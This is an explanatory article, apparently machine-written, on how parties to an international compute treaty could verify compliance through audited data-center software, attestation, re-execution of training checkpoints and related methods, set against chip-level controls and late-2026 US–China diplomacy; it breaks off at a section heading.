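# Enforcing international AI agreements without chip-level controls: audited data-center software and its alternatives

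## What would a compute treaty require, and why look beyond the chips?

A compute treaty is an international agreement that regulates the amount or use of the computing power ("compute") behind artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail how the parties to one might check on each other. Many of their proposals rely on functions built into AI chips that would report what the chips are doing or stop them from doing it. The alternatives rely instead on data-center software audited by outsiders, devices attached to cables and power supplies, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowing. Most of these also need penalties, because detecting a violation does not by itself stop it.

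### Training, inference and FLOP

Current AI models are very large collections of numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. Inference is using the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single such calculation. Both run on the same chips in the same data centers, which are buildings that hold thousands of AI chips along with the power, cooling and fast network links that let the chips work on one job.

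Regulators focus on compute because it is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make it useful for regulation: outsiders can detect the infrastructure that large training runs need, states can deny access to advanced chips, and regulators can set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has high-impact capabilities and attaches extra duties to such models. A US executive order required developers to report systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

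A rough calculation gives a feel for these numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, peaks at about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP then takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{10}\ \text{chip-seconds},$$

or about 290,000 chip-days. That is 3,000 chips for a little over three months, or 100,000 chips for three days. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses, so for the largest companies a run at the European threshold is the work of a long weekend. A check that takes weeks would arrive after such a run had finished.

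Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because frontier training compute doubles about every six months, according to Ansari. Developers report their own compute figures, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of confirming them or of catching a developer who stays below a threshold by splitting a run across reporting boundaries.

### Finding out, blocking and punishing

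Verification is finding out whether a party complies. Prevention is blocking the forbidden act, for instance with software that will not start a banned job. Enforcement is whatever makes parties follow the rule. If nothing blocks the act, enforcement depends on detecting violations and imposing consequences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, separates verification from enforcement and cites the nuclear precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states do with nuclear material. If it suspects a violation, it refers the case to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and they decide how to respond.

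The prover (the party that operates the data center and claims to comply) can always stop cooperating with the verifier (the party that checks the claim) before any forbidden job has come to light. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define this refusal as a violation itself, or treat it as a sign of a worse one. Without such a clause, refusing to cooperate would probably be the easiest way to cheat.

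Prevention is attractive because it does not depend on anyone having the political will to respond after a violation. But it also gives someone the power to shut off another country's data centers. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them.

### Four duties a treaty might impose

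Four possible treaty duties provide a useful test of enforcement methods. They were chosen for comparison and do not come from any draft treaty.

- Declaration: each party reports every training run above a FLOP threshold.
- Cap: no training run may exceed a set number of FLOP.
- Inference only: the data centers that the treaty covers may run existing models but may not train new ones.
- Halt: nobody trains a model beyond the present frontier.

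Some of these resemble rules in published work. Baker and colleagues' hypothetical rules include disclosing all frontier models and their training compute, and not developing or widely deploying a model while it would pose unmanageable risks. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", in which tamper-proof FLOP caps would stop a chip once it reached a threshold.

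Even a declaration duty, which looks mild, requires the verifier to have a fairly complete picture of what the data centers did, because it has to find what is missing from a list. A cap also requires someone to add up the pieces of a training run if a developer stops partway and resumes elsewhere under another name.

The inference-only rule depends on telling training from inference on identical machines, and the two overlap. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones, much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. Automatic classifiers have some success at spotting AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative settings. A treaty has to account for operators who disguise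 their work, but nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against them.

A halt resembles a very strict cap, and a verifier would look for much the same thing, a large training run. Missing one run is more serious under a halt than under a declaration duty, because the cheater may end up with the only model of its kind, rather than just depriving the other parties of some information. A cautious government would therefore need much stronger evidence that others were complying with a halt. Better algorithms make verification harder because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP.

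### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker and colleagues break the checking problem into four goals, two about the work that a prover declares and two about work that it might be hiding:

- The declarations are accurate: the models and outputs really came from the jobs that the prover describes.
- The declared work complies: the models, data and code have the properties that the rules demand.
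- Known data centers contain no undeclared work: declared jobs account for the use of their chips.
- No hidden data centers exist, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same job.

If all four hold, it follows that the prover has not used large-scale compute against the rules. "Large-scale" here means an amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. The framework does not cover smaller jobs. Baker and colleagues see a benefit in that, because it keeps inspectors away from ordinary computers, but they concede that dangerous uses of a frontier model may not need much compute.

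The framework mainly helps by showing where a scheme is weak. A prover who wants to cheat will pick the goal where the verifier is least likely to notice, so excellent monitoring of known data centers achieves little if a state can build a secret one. Baker and colleagues add the qualification that small violations can accumulate. For example, a data center with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available over 100 days. If declared jobs account for 95 per cent of them, 50,000 remain unexplained. By the estimate above, that is about a sixth of what a $10^{25}$ FLOP run needs, so six such data centers would together have room for the whole run.

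Checking that declared work complies with the four duties is comparatively easy, because they concern the size and kind of a job, not the behaviour of the resulting model. It becomes hard when a treaty demands, say, that models pass tests for dangerous capabilities, because those tests are immature. The main difficulty is in meeting the other three goals. An inference-only rule depends especially on accurate declarations, because the obvious way to cheat is to declare training as inference. Hidden data centers threaten all four duties.

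### Oversight inside the chip

Chip-level oversight means verification or enforcement by functions built into AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe several. A location report lets the owner prove roughly where a chip is, and therefore that nobody has smuggled it. One design measures how quickly the chip returns signed replies to servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from each server. Under offline licensing, a chip operates only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, and the authority that issues licences can decline to renew them. A workload report gives a trustworthy measurement of what a chip has done, such as the amount of computation or the hours of operation, without exposing the model. Related functions would show or limit how many chips share high-speed connections, because that number constrains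 the size of a training run.

More ambitious designs could apply a range of rules. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Ansari summarises from work by Petrie and colleagues, an auxiliary processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip, and can count operations without double-counting. Another of Petrie's designs spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance of use that runs down as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The obstacle is evidently readiness rather than chip area. Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and lack functional prototypes.

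### Reasons to look elsewhere

The most immediate reason to look beyond the chips is that a treaty signed tomorrow would have to cover chips already in use. Baker and colleagues warn that states may need to replace AI chips whose security features are too weak. The H100 has counters that track operations and data traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging. Firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) can access them, and Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary.

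Chip-level controls would take years to put in place. Ansari, writing in April 2026, repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the work had started that month, the controls would have been in place between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari also argues that the opportunity is closing, because hardware rules are practical only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips. Controls that Nvidia adds to its own chips would not cover chips designed by others, and China is trying to build its own supply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, although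 he thought the Chinese effort was "probably many years behind".

Distrust would remain even if the engineering went well. A Chinese operator has reason to fear that the United States could use an American chip's licensing function to shut it down, and an American verifier that a Chinese chip reports whatever its designers want it to. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of the on-chip approach, and they count checking whether a finished chip matches its published design as an open research problem. Two rivals could in principle agree on an open design and inspect samples, but they would be inspecting the most complicated objects that either of them manufactures.

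Baker and colleagues think chip-level oversight could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error, and software that an operator can rewrite is weaker evidence than a function fixed in silicon. But five of the six "layers" of verification they describe work from outside the chip: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and the like, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judged in 2025 that the personnel-based layers could offer some assurance with little preparation, while both the on-chip and the off-chip technology could probably be circumvented until research had progressed substantially.

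Researchers draw the line between hardware and non-hardware methods in different places. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards and switches as hardware, and they note that some hardware-enabled mechanisms need only new firmware or drivers. Ansari classifies the FlexHEG under on-chip metering, whereas Baker and colleagues give it as an example of an off-chip network tap. The most useful dividing line is whether a method depends on new functions in AI chips. Audited data-center software does not, even if it uses security features that current chips have, so it counts as non-hardware. Devices attached outside the chips are an intermediate option, because they have to be built and installed but don't require changes to the chips.

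### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China, the two states that any compute treaty would most need, held a dialogue on AI within their regular economic and trade consultations for the first time in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). They did not discuss chip export controls. Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The announcement gave no starting date for the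 channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it also didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

Trump opposed limits on AI development, however, telling reporters after the summit that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up." Almost every verification method would require a country to give outsiders some form of access.

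Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi called at the meeting for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump's position is unclear. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist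 regulation". Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers.

The United States and China had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report. No press account of the session or its results seems to have appeared by 4 December. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

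As of early December 2026, no binding compute treaty existed. In April, Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and the US-China understandings since then set no limit on compute and create no right to inspect a data center. Leading AI companies signed a White House accord in September, which iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* describes as a form of self-regulation. The accord places no obligation on any other state.

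## How would audited data-center software show that a country complies?

A country agrees to run a particular set of programs in the data centers that a treaty covers. The other parties have read the source code and know what the programs do. The programs record which jobs the machines run, and may block forbidden ones, and the country sends the other parties evidence drawn from those records. The programs can run on chips that are already installed. However, the country under suspicion controls the machines and can tamper with them.

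No complete proposal for such a scheme seems to exist, although several works describe parts of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists software audit trails that are hard to falsify as one of four routes to verification. Baker and colleagues outline "workload certificates", signed statements of how a job produced its result. The closest thing to a design for a whole data center is a short conference talk, Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025). Individual processors already have attestation features, which produce signed reports of which software a machine has started. Aarne proposed extending these features to everything in the building and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can check. Aarne also said that much of this technology exists but nobody has standardized it, and that countries can't really make agreements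 about something without a precise specification. The scheme described here therefore combines published components with ordinary practice in software security.

### The layers of the stack

A data center runs several layers of software, and each has a different view of a job.

- Firmware starts the processors, network cards and AI chips. It can check that the next layer is an approved version and stop any other from loading, but it holds little information about what a job is for.
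- The operating system controls access to memory, storage and the network. A hypervisor sits below it and divides one machine into several isolated ones. Either can record which programs sent work to the AI chips, and can deny a program access to them.
- The job scheduler assigns work to machines. Its records show how many chips a job uses, for how long and for which customer, and it can hold back a job that is too large or has no licence.
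- The AI framework is the library with which developers write their training code (PyTorch is a common one). Training is easiest to recognise here, because it requires calculating how each weight should change and inference does not. A restricted framework could simply lack the functions needed for training.
- The logging service collects records from the other layers, signs them and stores them. It blocks nothing.

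In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) discuss restricted frameworks, including ones that require developers to enter the size of their model before they can use the hardware. They caution that adapting an existing framework brings in vulnerabilities from code that wasn't written with security in mind. A developer might also bypass the framework and send instructions straight to the chips, so the operating system has to block direct access. Each layer is only as reliable as the layers below it, because a cheater who has altered the hypervisor, for example, can feed false information to everything above it.

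### One training job, from source code to report

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 100 billion weights on 8,000 H100 chips for 30 days, under a treaty that requires countries to declare runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Long before a job runs, reviewers from both sides read the source code of the stack. Computers run binaries, which a program called a compiler produces from source code, so the reviewers also need to know that the binary in the data center came from the code they read. They can check this if the developers use a reproducible build, which fixes the build conditions so that the same source always gives exactly the same binary. Each government then compiles the code on its own computers and compares the hashes of the results. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggested a similar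 method for military systems, in which inspectors would hash the code they had approved so that later inspectors could detect changes.

A compromised compiler could insert a hidden weakness into everything it compiles, including later versions of itself. To guard against this, each government can use its own compiler to build the agreed compiler from source, then use that copy to build the agreed compiler again. The two governments should end up with identical files. If they don't, one of them may have a compromised tool.

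Once the hashes match, the parties sign the release. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this kind of approval, which accepts an update once enough different authorised signers have validly signed it.

The data center then installs the release and restarts its machines. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains the "chain of trust" used during start-up. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and stores the hash in a protected register. A security processor can later sign the stored hashes with a private key that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The verifier compares this signed list, called the attestation, with the hashes of the approved release. The verifier also supplies a fresh random number for the security processor to include in the attestation, so the operator can't reuse an old one.

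Secure boot stops unapproved software from starting and needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation, by contrast, lets the software start and reports what it was, which requires a secret key inside the machine. Anyone who extracts that key can forge attestations. Both methods depend on a root of trust, a first component that nothing else checks.

An attestation made at start-up does not cover code or data loaded afterwards. Petrie and Aarne describe a method by the company EQTY Lab that fills this gap. Hardware keys in the processors sign a record of the initial software together with a temporary key, and the temporary key then signs all code and data loaded for training.

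In Baker and colleagues' outline, the company now declares whether its job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights, the training data and the usage data. The system software looks for discrepancies between the declaration and the chips' activity. During training, for instance, the chips repeatedly pool their calculations to update the weights, and the weights are the main output at the end. The software cannot assume that the output file is the real model, because a cheater could encode a forbidden model in harmless-looking output.

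While the job runs, the logging service records which chips are used, when they start and stop, and hashes of the model at the beginning and end. The list of chips matters because a cheater could mix compliant machines with others that keep no logs. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest either that compliant chips require a certificate from every other chip in the cluster, or that the coordinating processor record which chips are in the cluster.

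The chips and the duration give a first estimate of the compute. The job uses 240,000 chip-days, or about $2.1\times10^{10}$ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak speed that would be $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, twice the treaty threshold. At a more realistic 40 per cent of the peak it is $8.3\times10^{24}$, and the company has nothing to declare. So the scheduler's records alone cannot settle the matter. The framework can provide a second estimate, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If the log shows 13.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is

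$$6\times10^{11}\times1.38\times10^{13} \approx 8.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which agrees with the lower figure. With 20 trillion tokens the run would have needed $1.2\times10^{25}$, and the company would have had to declare it.

Companies treat numbers like these as trade secrets, so the verifier receives commitments instead. The logging service hashes each detailed record and sends the verifier only the signed hash, while the company keeps the record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes this arrangement for evidence from network taps. The verifier can later request a random selection of the records, which the company enters into a secure evaluation environment, and use the hashes to check whether anybody has changed them. The software has to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, a record that says only "training"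 or "inference" would have just two possible hashes, and the verifier could find the right one by trying both.

At regular intervals the country sends a compliance report, which might contain the attestations, the number of chips covered, their total hours of use, the declared runs and the number of commitments issued. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping a count of certificates in secure storage on the chips, so that an operator cannot omit a damaging one without leaving a gap in the count. The verifier would still have to check that the records are true, for example by re-running samples of the work.

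### Recording violations or blocking them

The same stack could operate in two modes. In reporting mode, every job runs, and the log shows any violation. In blocking mode, the scheduler starts a large job only if it comes with a licence, which is a signed permission for a job of that size and kind.

The advantage of blocking forbidden jobs shrinks when the violator is a government. As Petrie and Aarne point out, attested software can provide evidence of how somebody used the hardware, but nothing stops the operator from loading different software. A licence check in the scheduler would stop a company that runs the agreed stack from starting a forbidden job by mistake or against its government's wishes, but not a state that had decided to break the treaty and wiped the machines. The other parties would then notice only that attestations had stopped arriving, and how soon would depend on the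 reporting interval. The largest operators can finish a run in days, so monthly reports would be far too slow and the machines would need to attest every few hours.

Petrie and Aarne suggest making the block harder to remove by using new firmware to add offline licensing. Licences would be renewed only if the evidence showed compliance. This would require help from the chip manufacturers and would turn the scheme into chip-level oversight, raising the same fear of a foreign off-switch. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a known set of the prover's own chips grants the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier then knows about every licence but can't veto any.

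Blocking also makes errors more harmful. If the software mistakes a weather simulation for a training run, reporting it leads to questions, while blocking it stops the simulation. Reporting also lets the verifier improve its tests later. Petrie and Aarne propose re-examining old logs whenever a better classifier becomes available, so a cheater has to worry about future detection methods as well as present ones.

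| Treaty duty | Reporting mode | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Lists large runs, with chips and duration | Adds little, but could hold a run until the operator declares it |
| Cap | Adds up the FLOP of connected runs | Stops a run that has used up its allowance |
| Inference only | Records jobs that update weights | Provides a framework without training functions |
| Halt | Reveals a violation, perhaps too late | Blocks large training runs while the agreed software stays installed |

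The declaration duty is the best match because the log contains more or less what a country would have to declare. A cap requires more bookkeeping to catch split runs. The log would have to record which earlier model each run started from and carry over that model's FLOP. Simple addition can count some operations twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip keeps a single running total, the count becomes 5,000 instead of 3,000. They avoid this by keeping a separate count for each source.

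A developer could also smuggle in the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would delay incoming data unless it had an audited explanation. They estimate that if runs had to stop at $10^{26}$ FLOP and unexplained data had to wait three months, reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. They designed these rules for a device on the chip's data path, but audited software could also apply them, with weaker protection against tampering.

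If a rule allowed only inference, a framework without training functions would block the obvious violation, which is training in the data center itself. The data center could still generate attempts at reinforcement learning tasks and send them to a training site elsewhere. Software alone looks inadequate for enforcing a halt, because a state that wanted to break the halt would have a strong motive and the means to replace the software stack.

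### How rivals could trust the same code

A government would not rely on a rival's assurance that the code is safe, so each party's own security agencies would have to review it. An international body could coordinate these reviews, and publishing the code would let independent researchers look for mistakes too.

The amount of code is a serious problem. Baker and colleagues note that Linux, the most likely starting point for the operating system, has millions of lines. They add that researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. They are more optimistic about hypervisors, some of which have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert they interviewed thought one such hypervisor, KVM, would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. An operating system built only for AI work could also leave out a lot of code,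 such as graphics and most device drivers.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, name three open projects that could supply components. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core that controls access to the machine. It has a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification, which very few operating systems have, but the proof doesn't cover the other software an AI data center needs, such as chip drivers. OpenTitan is an open design for a hardware root of trust, and Caliptra is one intended for data-center chips. Outsiders can study both designs, but a chip made without Caliptra can't gain it through a software update. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier would need to confirm that an open root of trust is connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. Aarne and Petrie say that such projects usually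 have limited resources, and that governments could easily change this.

A published design can still contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in ways that were hard to see. They suggest that rivals design components jointly and make each other justify every choice. If the parties can't cooperate that closely, each bloc can build its own version of a component to the same specification, and the system compares the outputs. In the data-center software stack, an American and a Chinese logging service would both process the same job. A mistake or a planted backdoor in one of them would show up as a disagreement, unless both had the same flaw. Two services cost more than one to build and maintain, but the logging service is a small part of the stack.

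Mittelsteadt argued in 2021 that states were unlikely to let inspectors examine their operating systems, which are central to a computer and often highly secret. He was writing about military equipment such as drones. The objection is much weaker for an operating system that the parties write together and publish, because inspectors would read the shared code and a country would not have to reveal the software in its weapons. The AI chips' firmware, the lowest layer of the stack, is the hardest to open to review because it is generally proprietary and, in most cases, only the manufacturer can sign a new version.

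### Approving updates

The parties would have to revise the software regularly, because AI methods change and reviewers will find mistakes. Aarne and Petrie propose rules for updating devices attached to AI chips, and most of these rules also apply to data-center software. In their basic scheme, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each change, so any of them can veto it. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, but a majority can extend it if the group can't agree on a replacement.

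In their design, the device locks when its software expires. Audited software in reporting mode can let an outdated machine keep running, because the attestation shows which version the machine is running and the other parties can treat an outdated version as a breach. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider voluntary updates sufficient if the purpose is only to provide evidence.

A state could still exploit the timing of an update. If everyone agrees to a stricter version, one state might delay installing it until the others have, and use the interval for a run that the new rules forbid. If a single signature were enough to extend the old version, a state could also secretly sign an extension and keep some data centers on the old version. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring several signatures for an extension and using "rollback protection", which prevents a machine from returning to an earlier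 version.

Security fixes are harder to reconcile with a veto. A flaw in the logging service gives whoever knows about it a way to cheat, and publishing the fix reveals the flaw to everyone else. The parties would want to approve the fix within days, but reviewers need time to check it for new weaknesses. One compromise is to require more signatures for bigger changes. Petrie and Aarne would require a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a setting within an agreed range. A treaty might add a fast procedure for narrow security fixes, with a full review afterwards.

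### Keeping weights and customer data secret

Commitments keep the detailed records at home until the verifier asks to examine some of them. The parties then need a way to run a test on secret data and release only the answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains that software can be better at this than people because a human inspector remembers what he sees, whereas all parties can inspect a program down to the last byte and confirm that it releases only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the idea by inspecting code together and then running it on private data from several organizations.

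The software would show compliance through confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a program and its data even from the machine's operator. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the technique to safety tests, so auditors and users can verify the results without access to the proprietary model. The verifier can also keep its test questions secret, so the company cannot train the model to pass them. Baker and colleagues note that the company can still protect itself by checking that the test outputs very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

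Harack thinks current confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but should not be trusted with state secrets, because its designers did not expect attacks by great powers. Even if confidential computing worked perfectly, the compliance report would show a rival roughly how much computing power the country had and when it was being used. Rounding the figures, or reporting only whether a total exceeded a limit, would reveal less but make discrepancies harder to spot.

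### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses many of these techniques in Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles AI requests too hard for its phones and computers to process themselves. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the problem this system addresses: a cloud provider can promise not to keep a user's data, but outsiders normally can't check, and a later software version may start logging data without anyone noticing.

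The service began in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips. According to Converge Digest, every server sends the user's device an attestation, and a public log lets anyone check it against the software Apple has released. A device can therefore withhold its request from a server that runs an unlisted version. Apple also publishes the software and research tools so outsiders can look for flaws.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it uses Nvidia chips to run models built with Google's Gemini technology. WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that release is planned for the fall of 2026. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish all the binaries, as before, but said the full set of protections would be phased in during a summer preview. Apple also lists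 accountants' quarterly audit reports on how it sets up and checks the servers, for periods ending between July 2025 and April 2026.

The Google version resembles a treaty arrangement more closely, because Apple controls the software and another company runs the data center. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports two precautions that negotiators could copy. Apple records all the Google hardware in the system in a ledger from which it cannot remove entries. Components that an attacker could use to steal user data need attestations from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. For a treaty, one of those vendors could be American and the other Chinese.

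Apple's promise to its users is nevertheless much easier to check than a state's promise to a rival. A user's device withholds its request if the server's attestation fails, so the server gets no data to misuse. A data center that secretly trains a model needs nothing from the verifier and can carry on after a failed attestation. Apple's promise also covers only the servers that a device contacts, whereas a treaty has to account for every large data center, including those that never communicate with outsiders. Finally, Apple alone approves the software, which its customers accept because they already trust the company to some extent, but neither the United States nor China would give the other that role.

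### Adopting the software alone or together

A country could adopt the stack unilaterally. It would find the practical problems early and give rivals evidence about its behaviour, but it would learn nothing about theirs. Countries could also adopt the stack reciprocally, installing the software together and exchanging reports. A third option is a conditional promise, such as a commitment to run the stack once two named rivals do and for as long as their attestations keep arriving. This limits the risk of one-sided restraint, although a technical failure in one country could lead the others to suspend their reporting unless the agreement allowed time for repairs. In each case, a pilot in a few commercial data centers would be a sensible start because it wouldn't expose military work.

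Speed is probably the best argument for the software. Chip-level controls would take years to spread, while software can use features already on sale. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products from AMD, Intel, ARM and the main cloud companies. But in April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked on only one server at a time, too few for a training run across thousands of chips. Reaching agreement might also take longer than writing the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rivals could need years of collaboration before they both trusted a shared data center's hardware and software.

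The software should also be cheap compared with replacing the chips. The main expenses would be engineering, repeated audits and some lost performance. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent, and about 5 per cent if regulations demanded it. Mistakes in software are easier to correct than mistakes in chips, so the parties could start with a modest requirement to make declarations and tighten the rules after they had seen the system work.

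In reporting mode, the software also intrudes less on sovereignty than a licensing chip, because no foreign authority can switch anything off and a government that regrets the agreement can remove the software. Because the government has that freedom, the other parties can conclude less from the software's reports. Petrie and Aarne judge that this kind of software is probably not secure against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access. They consider it potentially adequate for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it, and useful between states while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware.

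## How can an outsider check that the software's records are true?

An operator who can tamper with the software can also invent its records. A commitment stops the operator from changing a record later, but doesn't show that the record was true when it was made. The verifier therefore needs a test that the operator can't pass just by writing a plausible log. The most developed test is re-execution, in which the verifier reruns part of a declared job on a computer it trusts and checks whether it gives the declared result. A cheater can easily claim that 8,000 chips ran for a month training an approved model, but it is much harder to supply intermediate results that match a real calculation without doing the calculation.

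Re-execution applies only to jobs that appear in the log. To find out whether any jobs are missing, the verifier has to use compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the data center's total capacity.

### Re-running part of a training run

During training, developers routinely save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the code and the training data used next can repeat that stretch of training and should get roughly the same next checkpoint.

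Jia and colleagues used this property in 2021 for "proof-of-learning", a way for developers to back up a claim that they had trained a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted it to treaties. Under this plan, the chips' firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For every snapshot, the prover must supply a training transcript containing the data, settings and checkpoints of the run that supposedly produced it. The two sides then check together whether retraining from the transcript would lead to the snapshot. The snapshots require trustworthy chip firmware, so they are a form of chip-level oversight. But audited software could record the transcripts, and a verifier can test a transcript without snapshots.

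*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shows how to check a transcript, or record, of a training run, a problem it calls "proof-of-training-data". The transcript has to be faithful, meaning that training on the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next. It also has to be unique, meaning that the party supplying it could not have found different data that would lead to the same final weights.

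To test faithfulness, the verifier takes two neighbouring checkpoints, $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$, retrains from the earlier one and obtains $\hat W_i$. Small hardware effects usually prevent an exact match, so the verifier calculates a relative error:

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

The verifier divides the distance between the recorded weights and the re-run weights by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. If the developer recorded the segment honestly, the result is small, but the verifier has to set a limit on how large it can be. Lowering the limit lets fewer forgeries through but rejects more honest developers.

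Uniqueness needs other defences. A prover could simply claim that the "random" starting weights were already the final ones. A cleverer prover could craft training data that pushes the weights in any direction. Choi and colleagues therefore propose deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed that the prover commits to in a way the verifier can check.

Because re-running training takes a lot of computation, the verifier can also apply a lighter test to every segment. Models do unusually well on data they have just been trained on, and in experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models (small language models of up to a billion weights in these tests) this effect was strongest at the next checkpoint. The verifier can test a few pieces of the declared data at each checkpoint and see whether the effect peaks right after the records say the data was used. This helps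 against "gluing", where the prover joins parts of different runs and presents them as one. Only the segment containing the join is false, so random re-runs would probably miss it.

The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run. They will almost certainly miss a change to only a few pieces of data, which is a serious weakness if the treaty bans particular training material but matters little if it limits FLOP. Choi and colleagues also assume that the verifier is allowed to see the weights and data and will keep them secret. A rival government would not get that access, so the re-run would have to take place somewhere both sides trust.

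### Forgeries that survive a re-run

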